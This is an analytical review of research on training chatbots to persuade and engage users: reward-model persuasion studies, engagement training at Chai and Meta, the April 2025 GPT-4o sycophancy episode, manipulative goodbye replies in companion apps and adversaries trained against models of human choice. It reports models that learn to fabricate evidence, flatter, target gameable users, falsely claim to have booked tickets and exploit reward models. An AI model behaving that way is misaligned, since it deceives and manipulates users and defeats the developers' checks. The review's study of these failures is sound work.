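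The paper's abstract says training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure matches the result for the smallest model in the table, since 3.04 is 51% of 5.93. The same calculation gives about 32% for the open-source models together and about 6% for the commercial ones, so 51% is a poor guide to what a leading AI company would gain.

With the reward model's help, the small Llama model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and scored at least 12 replies at every turn, so the complete system was not small. Anyone copying it would also need records of tens of thousands of conversations.

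Telling a chatbot to argue with facts and evidence worked about as well as using the reward model. It made the chatbot 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers knew to prefer this instruction because they had tested eight on thousands of people. Theory would not have been enough to identify it, since two other strategies with support in earlier research, deep canvassing and appeals to the person's moral values, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. Testing eight instructions and keeping the best one also uses pooled outcome data, but it takes far fewer resources than training a reward model.

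The gains from the choice of chatbot, instruction, training and personal data partly add up. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of these. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

### Why imitating successful conversations failed

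The researchers also tried the more obvious method of training the open-source models to imitate successful conversations. They used about 9,000 after which people agreed much more than their initial opinion and background would have predicted. This added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Luck may explain the failure. Suppose the persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and other influences on people's answers bring the total standard deviation to 15. The top quarter of conversations will then score about 19 points above average, but only 3²/15², or 4%, of that lead comes from real differences in persuasiveness, which is less than 1 point. The rest comes from participants who were easy to persuade or who moved the slider carelessly. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the result of one conversation is weak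 evidence of how good its arguments were. The reward model's data was also noisy, but it included failures as well as successes, so the model could learn by comparing them.

A smaller experiment seems to contradict both results. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. The first stage used conspiracy websites, so that the model would stop refusing to write persuasive text. The second trained it to imitate a collection of written arguments. The third used preference optimisation, a method that uses outcome data without a separate reward model. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim that had changed readers' opinions by different amounts, and trained the model to favour the more successful one. The second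 stage made the texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than conspiracy training alone. The third added only 0.03, which was not significant.

But with about 167 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. If opinions have an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, the 2.32-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found for open-source models is about 0.15 standard deviations, so Dalmiere and colleagues would probably have missed a gain of that size. Imitation may also have helped their model simply because it had just been trained on conspiracy websites. Such a model probably argues badly, so almost any training on competent arguments would improve it.

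### Why the commercial models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent replies. If the candidates are much alike, choosing the best one gains little. The rough formula for tailoring applies here too. The gain is about r × σ × E(K), where r is the reward model's accuracy in ranking the candidates, σ is the spread in their persuasiveness, and E(K) is the expected maximum, which is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If we crudely treat a whole conversation as a single choice, a gain of 2.32 points from 12 candidates implies that r × σ is about 1.4, and a gain of 0.80 from 20 implies about 0.4.

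The August 2024 GPT-4o gained the least in the third experiment, even though most of the reward model's training conversations came from it and the reward model should therefore have judged its replies well. This favours the explanation that the product was lower because the replies were too similar to one another, rather than because the reward model was worse at judging the commercial models' replies. However, the differences among the four commercial models are small enough to be due to chance. If similarity is the problem, a company could avoid it by letting the reward model choose between strategies as well as wordings.

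### More claims and lower accuracy

The open-source models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation when the reward model selected their replies, although no one had designed it to favor facts. The share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy by having a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. For the commercial models in the third experiment, the reward model had no measurable effect on accuracy.

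Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy much more. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 most promising conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate.

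The researchers assigned the reward model and the instructions at random, so the experiments show that these changed persuasion, the number of claims and accuracy, but not that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. Showing that would require varying the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, which nobody did. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the claims played a causal role because persuasion and the number of claims usually rose together. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.77, but with so few strategies the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

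Some of the numbers don't fit this explanation well. At the average rate of 0.3 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of what the reward model gained for the open-source models. The reward model must have selected mostly for something else, perhaps claims that mattered more to the listener. The rate also varies a good deal. In one set of conversations, the instruction to use facts added about 6 claims and 2.65 points over the plain instruction. In the third experiment, it added about 17 claims but only 2.81 points. The instruction also told chatbots to lead with their strongest evidence and address common misconceptions, so some of the effect attributed to the number of claims may come from better arguments. Researchers could separate the two by giving a chatbot a fixed set of true claims and randomly varying how many it may use.

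There is less reason to think that the false claims were what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. But its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The inaccuracy may result from having to make many claims quickly, since a model that must produce 25 facts in nine minutes will run out of good ones to use.

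### Changing the persuader itself

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, whereas best-of-N selection only chooses among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. The chatbot generates many conversations, and the training process gives each one a reward based on its result, then adjusts the chatbot to make replies like those that earned high rewards more likely. After enough rounds, the chatbot may write things it would almost never have written before.

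Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another language model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns, and the juror stated a probability of conviction after each turn. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in that probability.

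The researchers tested the results on 100 cases kept out of the training, with a stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised this to an average of 59% before training and 96% after 100 rounds. Over the same period, its claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. In the case of a man who shot a bricklayer in 1804, during a panic about a ghost in Hammersmith, the prosecutor claimed without evidence that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

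The reward did not depend on whether the evidence was real or invented. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the prosecutor could have improved honestly, but the training did not favour honesty. Fabrication increased even when the same models sold houses or gave nutrition advice, although the researchers had trained them only on trials.

Some of the false claims may not have been lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications when Wei and colleagues asked whether the statements were true. Additional training made detection nearly perfect, but the models still used manipulative tactics about as often as before. Written guidance on which tactics to avoid helped at first, but its effect faded as training continued to reward only belief change.

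Reducing the reward each time the model used a manipulative tactic worked better. It cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter. The best results came from combining the penalty with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion by GPT-5.4-mini. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced manipulative tactics by about 60% and still increased the shift in belief by 49%. A company can therefore train a model to persuade with less fabrication, but it has to give up some persuasion and pay for the monitoring.

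### A reward at every turn

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't identify which reply changed the listener's mind. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, addressed this by measuring the listener's state after every turn. The listener was a language model with a hidden personality that included a reason to resist, such as a dislike of pressure or a belief tied to its identity. After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader for any improvement in the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and discarded the copy so that the questions never affected the conversation.

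In 120 test scenarios on subjects such as health care and financial advice, the persuader trained this way won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without these rewards and 25.8% for the best model without any such training. Refusal rates were about the same for all three. The first persuader did better mainly because fewer of its conversations ended without a decision.

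### From simulated listeners to people

Together, these papers show that rewarding belief change alone can teach a model to fabricate when fabrication persuades the listener, and that frequent feedback makes training more effective. But their listeners were language models, so the results don't show that people would be equally gullible. The Old Bailey juror heard no defence lawyer, while a real borrower can look up the interest rate or ask his brother. The human experiments also give some reason to doubt that people would be as gullible, since encouraging the Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But none of those experiments trained a chatbot over many rounds of human reactions, so they can't rule out that such training would also lead to fabrication.

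Simulated listeners also provide data that people can't. A simulated listener can have the same first conversation four times, which lets the training compare four attempts on an identical listener, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. A person would also notice if a chatbot asked about their beliefs after every reply, and might become suspicious.

The number of conversations needed is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues used 14,400, going through 1,800 training scenarios twice with four conversations per scenario each time. A loan assistant with a million conversations a year would have that many in about five days, although the company would need more because human responses are noisier. The company would more likely train the assistant against a reward model built from people's past responses. The assistant could then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes by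 producing replies that score well but don't persuade real borrowers. The company would have to keep collecting new responses to correct the reward model.

### Whether more data would reveal differences between people

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model also received data about the participant for about half of its training conversations, so it could have learned that different replies persuade different people. In the four sets of conditions that used a reward model, personal data added between 0.35 and 0.94 points, with a precision-weighted average of about 0.7. The average was about 0.4 in the conditions without a reward model, but chance could easily explain the difference.

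There may have been too little data to detect more. Most of the issues came from a set of about 26,000 conversations on 697 subjects, or about 37 per subject. Only half of these conversations, about 19 per subject, included personal data. By the earlier calculation, measuring how one trait changes the response to one pair of messages can take more than 10,000 people. A reward model can do better by applying patterns from one subject to another, but only if the same kinds of people respond to the same kinds of argument on both. For example, 19 conversations on each subject would be too few to show that older people like cost arguments about railways but dislike them about hospitals.

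With millions of conversations, a company might learn such patterns. They would help much only if the gains so far are small because the predictions were poor, not because people differ little. Either way, more data would improve predictions of what works on people in general, and those predictions already produced the larger gain in the open-source models.

All of this assumes that the company knows what its users believed before and after a conversation. A company running an ordinary assistant has no reason to ask them, and its logs mainly record what people typed, clicked and came back for. But it could find out with a short survey. If a service with 1.2 billion weekly users surveyed one in 10,000 of them each week and a tenth of those answered, it would take about five weeks to match the 56,283 conversations. The company could also have a language model estimate people's opinions from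 their messages. These estimates would be rough. A large sample would cancel out random errors, but not systematic ones such as mistaking politeness for agreement. If the goal were to get people to take out a loan, the company could train directly on who signed, without knowing what anyone believed.

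## Training chatbots on engagement and approval

A chatbot company can record whether users replied, came back the next day or pressed a thumbs-up button, even if it never learns what they believe or buy. These records cost almost nothing to collect, and companies already train chatbots on them.

### How Chai turned conversations into labels

The best-documented case is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company behind the app used its users' conversations to make people stay longer. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open-source language model. The company had fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

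The researchers took most of their labels from what users did after each reply, so nobody had to read the conversations and grade them. In one set of labels, a reply was a success if the user then sent at least one more message. The researchers later raised this to two messages, which worked better. In another set, a reply was a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. A third set used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Labels like these are crude, since a reply can be labeled a failure just because the user's bus arrived and they stopped chatting, but such errors average out over many records.

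The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels and used it to pick the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, a method called best-of-N selection. The company tested this by randomly assigning users to the same chatbot with or without a reward model. For the more promising versions, it followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The table shows the results of one of these tests.

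| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%. The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that wants people to come back can't simply train for long conversations. Star ratings were less useful for training than user behaviour. Reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by at most 10%, perhaps because 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars.

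According to the paper's abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to another version of GPT-J. The abstract also links the 70% to the increase in retention, but conversations were only 17% longer in the group whose retention rose by 30%.

### What more data added

Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each consisting of a reply and the conversation before it. Every tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off. Over the whole range, the extra data added about 30 points. Another 14 points came from having the reward model read the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges.

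Because each tenfold increase in data adds about the same gain, each further gain takes more data than the last. Going from 1 million rows to 10 million adds 11 points, and the next 11 points take another 90 million rows. A service with a billion users can collect that many rows, but a small competitor can't. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points.

Generating more candidates also made conversations longer, by 6.9% with 8 candidates and 13.6% with 16, compared with 4. This is close to what the rough formula predicts, since E(K) is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.42 for 8 and 1.77 for 16. The company stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

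The reward model had no profile of the user, so these gains came from pooled data and the conversation itself. A company today may see smaller gains, because GPT-J was a weak chatbot by current standards, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues a reward model also helped weaker models most.

### Later evidence from companies

Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), again compares chatbots by retention and the time each visiting user spends. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from Meta, describing 15 generations of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected new conversations, updated its reward models and used them to train the next version.

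The main reward came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues found users' own behaviour too noisy for that role. They predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all. Chai's gains were larger, but Meta compared each version with a predecessor that it had already improved.

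Version 12, the exception, shows how this kind of training can fail. On conversations from users, the reward model rated it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, more than for any successful version, yet people used it 2.9% less. The chatbot had learned to give responses that the reward model wrongly rated highly. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

Companies use engagement as a target even for mental health chatbots. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the instructions of one such chatbot, Ash. The company rejects any new version that does worse on tests for safety or flattery, then tests the rest on live users, mainly by measuring whether they return the next day. *SAGE* argues that nobody can measure clinical benefits until enough users come back, which is reasonable for a new product. But under this measure, a user who doesn't return because Ash solved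 their problem in one conversation counts as a failure.

Training on approval can encourage a chatbot to end conversations, whereas Chai's continuation label rewards keeping them going. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant partly on heart reactions, which users leave on about one reply in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts got 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart on a parting message. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

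### Singling out the users who reward harm

Chatbot users, unlike paid annotators, reveal a good deal about themselves before giving feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with that information when a few users approve of harmful replies. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

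In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice. The researchers made the rest "gameable", meaning they approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model could read a short background on each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

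Such a small group is enough as long as the model can tell gameable users from everyone else. Suppose that encouragement gains one point with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points on average, while one that encouraged only the gameable 2% would gain 0.02. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the training opposes it. Tests that average over all users are also insensitive to this targeting. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

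The safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one of those, the chatbot's booking tool was broken and users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of the trip when trained with it.

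Williams and colleagues created both the minority of gameable users and the clues that identified them, so their results can't show how common such users are. Real ones may also be harder to recognise. Sabour and colleagues found no reliable sign of who was vulnerable, though a model trained on millions of ratings would not be limited to the characteristics researchers chose to test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

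A milder failure reached the public on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The problem was sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

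The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. It measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so flattery would have looked like an improvement.

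People's preferences don't always reward flattery this much. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, people preferred the more agreeable reply 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was 11 percentage points in another dataset and under 2 in the third. It was often largest when the user was right.

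Training can amplify a weak preference, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions stressed either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with the two kinds of judge differed by 0.3 percentage points in how often they agreed inappropriately, and after 1,000 steps they differed by 3 points. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows how amplification can happen rather than how large it usually is.

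### Whether knowing the user increases flattery

OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) looked for a broad effect using two weeks of everyday chats from 38 US students. The study asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

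Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile that summarised the student's chats raised this rate by 45 percentage points. The profile raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Giving the first three models the chats themselves raised their rates by only 2 to 12 points.

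Something other than knowledge of the student may have made the models flatter. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which could explain much of its effect. In the two models where Jain and colleagues could check, flattery was no more common when the model judged the student's personality more accurately. Llama's flattery rate also rose by 15 points after conversations unrelated to the student. By contrast, political explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

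Bhattacharjee and colleagues found stronger evidence that the content of a profile matters. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite undeserved agreement. Adding the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while another user's profile made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 2.4 points.

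The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so a company can probably offer memory without adding much flattery.

### Replies to a goodbye

A chatbot that has learned to prolong conversations has the most to gain when a user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied that moment by having GPT-4o pose as a user of six companion apps, exchange a few messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used some form of emotional manipulation: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used any.

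The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. In another, 1,137 adults read such an exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
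|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| The chatbot will suffer | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| A hint at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues describe its effect as a 14-fold increase in messages, though the increase calculated from the averages in the table is nearly 16-fold. The ratio is so large because hardly anybody writes again after a neutral goodbye. People sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. The experiment had told them to leave, and people with somewhere to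 go might be harder to keep in the conversation.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Some people were hostile ("Are you threatening me?"), but many more were polite, even to a chatbot that claimed to have grabbed their arm.

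The clumsier tactics, pleading and pretended restraint, caused most of the annoyance and left people much more inclined to quit, whereas the hint had no measurable downside. Chai labels a reply a success if the user sends two more messages, so training on that label would usually reward the hint. De Freitas and colleagues studied only what the apps wrote, so their study doesn't show whether the apps learned these replies from engagement data. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps, although its training on engagement is the best documented. Chatbots that play characters may simply be imitating clingy people in fiction.

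### From attention to influence

None of these companies reported whether users' opinions or decisions changed, but the more people use a service, the more chances it has to influence them. In Chai's best retention test, 30% more users were active on day 30 and conversations were 17% longer. If both held on the same day, that group sent about 52% more messages. If each exchange had the same small influence as before, total influence would also rise by about half, although the chatbot would be no more persuasive.

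But the extra exchanges probably have less influence than the others, because little persuasion can happen while someone is repeating that they have to go. Training on approval also favours agreement, while changing somebody's opinion usually means disagreeing with them first. When Williams and colleagues trained their model on approval from users who asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever each user already thought. A chatbot like that may harden people's opinions, but it would be bad at moving them towards a view the company had chosen. It would encourage a man who already wanted the loan and support the doubts of one who did not. The reward models trained on belief change, by contrast, push a chatbot to change what users think.

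An article by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, reports that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to behave prosocially and more dependent on the AI.

Training on approval can produce unintended persuasion if users' actions affect their later ratings of the chatbot. Williams and colleagues simulated people who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more of the simulated users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but loans could create a similar incentive. Borrowers may be relieved when the money arrives and regret the loan months later. An assistant trained on ratings from the first week after the loan would learn to recommend borrowing,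 even if its owner earned nothing from it.

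## Steering choices with models learned from many people

A company with records of many people's choices can train a model to imitate those people, then search for whatever pushes the model towards a particular choice. It can test thousands of ideas on the model and use only the successful ones on real people.

### Training an adversary against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this method in three simple games. In the first, players chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and each choice earned either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. The researchers wanted players to prefer one square, called the target. Before each choice, their software set which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. It could therefore influence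 players only through the timing of the rewards.

The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past events, on the choices of 484 people who had played the ordinary game. After each round, the network received the player's choice and its result and predicted the next choice. Such a network can learn habits that standard theories miss. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a similar game, healthy and depressed players were less likely to repeat a choice just after it was rewarded, whereas standard learning models predict the opposite. The study's network also predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than those models did.

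Next, the researchers froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, against it. The adversary earned a reward every time the network chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people.

Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. The network now only tracked each player's real choices, and the adversary used the network's memory of the game so far to place the next rewards.

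The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key for a common "go" signal and hold back for a rare "no-go" signal. The adversary chose the order of the signals to cause mistakes. In the third game, players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary, which acted as trustee. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return.

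| Game | People used to train the network | New people tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, averaged over all choices | 50% if players had no preference |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors in 350 trials (3.3%) | 9.5 errors (2.7%) with a random order |
| Trust | 232 | 209 | Trustee earned significantly more | Trustee that made random repayments |

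The 50% in the first game is an assumption, not a result from a control group. In the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues measured earnings rather than a share of choices. They also trained a trustee to make both sides' earnings more equal, and it did so with another 155 people, so the same method can be used for a helpful purpose.

In the game with two squares, the adversary placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The profit-seeking trustee made large repayments early to encourage investment, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

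These adversaries needed no profile of the player. Two of them adapted to the player's moves during the game, but the one in the go/no-go game had no information about the individual. It relied only on pooled data, which showed that people make more mistakes late in the task, so it placed more no-go signals there.

Data from real people made a large difference. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard theory in which each reward raises a player's estimate of an option's value. This adversary got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network trained on people to choose it only 58% of the time.

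### A contest between models and psychological hunches

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a contest using the same two-option game, to find out whether quantitative models of choice could influence people more efficiently than the qualitative principles psychologists usually rely on. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem built the top entry on a qualitative principle, that people like regularity. Their 2025 paper, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describes an algorithm that first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player committed to the target again. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same rate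 as with the learned adversary.

A company therefore doesn't always need a model of its users to steer them, because a good idea can work as well. The learned method has the advantage of not depending on anyone having such an idea, and Dezfouli and colleagues applied it to three different games. A company could also combine the two by having an adversary fine-tune a pattern that a psychologist suggested.

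Steering cost the players a little money. Under the winning algorithm, players with little preference for either option collected 28 rewards on average, while those with a stronger preference collected 24.6.

### How far these games are from real decisions

The players had no reason to prefer one square to the other, so a small push could determine their choice. The software also controlled all the feedback they received. By contrast, a borrower has reasons for and against a loan, decides once, and gets much of the feedback from their bank balance.

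Interventions that work well in a game may have very little effect outside it. The winning algorithm's effect was 1.16 standard deviations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast such results with a meta-analysis of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The estimated average effect in that meta-analysis was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for selective publication. They argue that 1.16 may be a lower bound on the algorithm's potential effect in the game, because they made several design decisions arbitrarily.

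The games most resemble products that repeatedly give people small rewards. A companion app could time its affection much as the algorithm timed its payments. However, its users would have to want the affection, and they could get some elsewhere.

### Large models of human behaviour

Dezfouli and colleagues had to train a new network for each game. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built a single model, Centaur, for any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They made it by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments.

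They then tested it on people who were not in its training data. The percentages here are converted from the paper's log-likelihoods and give the typical probability that a model assigned to the choice a person actually made. Centaur scored about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. On a familiar task with a new cover story, Centaur scored 60% and the specialised model 54%. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, Centaur scored only 19%, still ahead of Llama's 15%.

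Training an adversary requires simulating a person, which is harder than predicting a person's next choice. Suppose players nearly always repeat their last choice. A model that always predicts a repeat will usually be right, because each prediction starts from what the person actually did. But if the model plays alone, with each choice based on its own last one, it will choose the same square forever, and an adversary trained against it will learn nothing useful about how to make people switch.

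Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. When they let it play alone and then swapped which option gave the higher reward, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another game, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and exploration in that game, so the two groups disagree about how well Centaur simulates people.

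*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the mental processes behind it. That matters to psychologists, but a company selling loans mainly needs the model to predict accurately, whether or not it explains why an approach works. A model without the right mechanism may become inaccurate when the adversary uses an unusual approach. This could explain why the learned adversary moved its simulated players to the target 76% of the time but real ones only 70%, although Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the cause was a difference between the groups of players.

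### Simulated individuals

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it will answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans, each based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins completed 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the answer scale.

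| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record was hardly more accurate than demographics, but it better captured how people differ from one another, which matters more for personalisation. If correlations of this size also held for people's responses to messages, then with ten messages and a spread of 1 point, the rough formula for tailoring would give a gain of 0.30 points with the full record and 0.22 with demographics.

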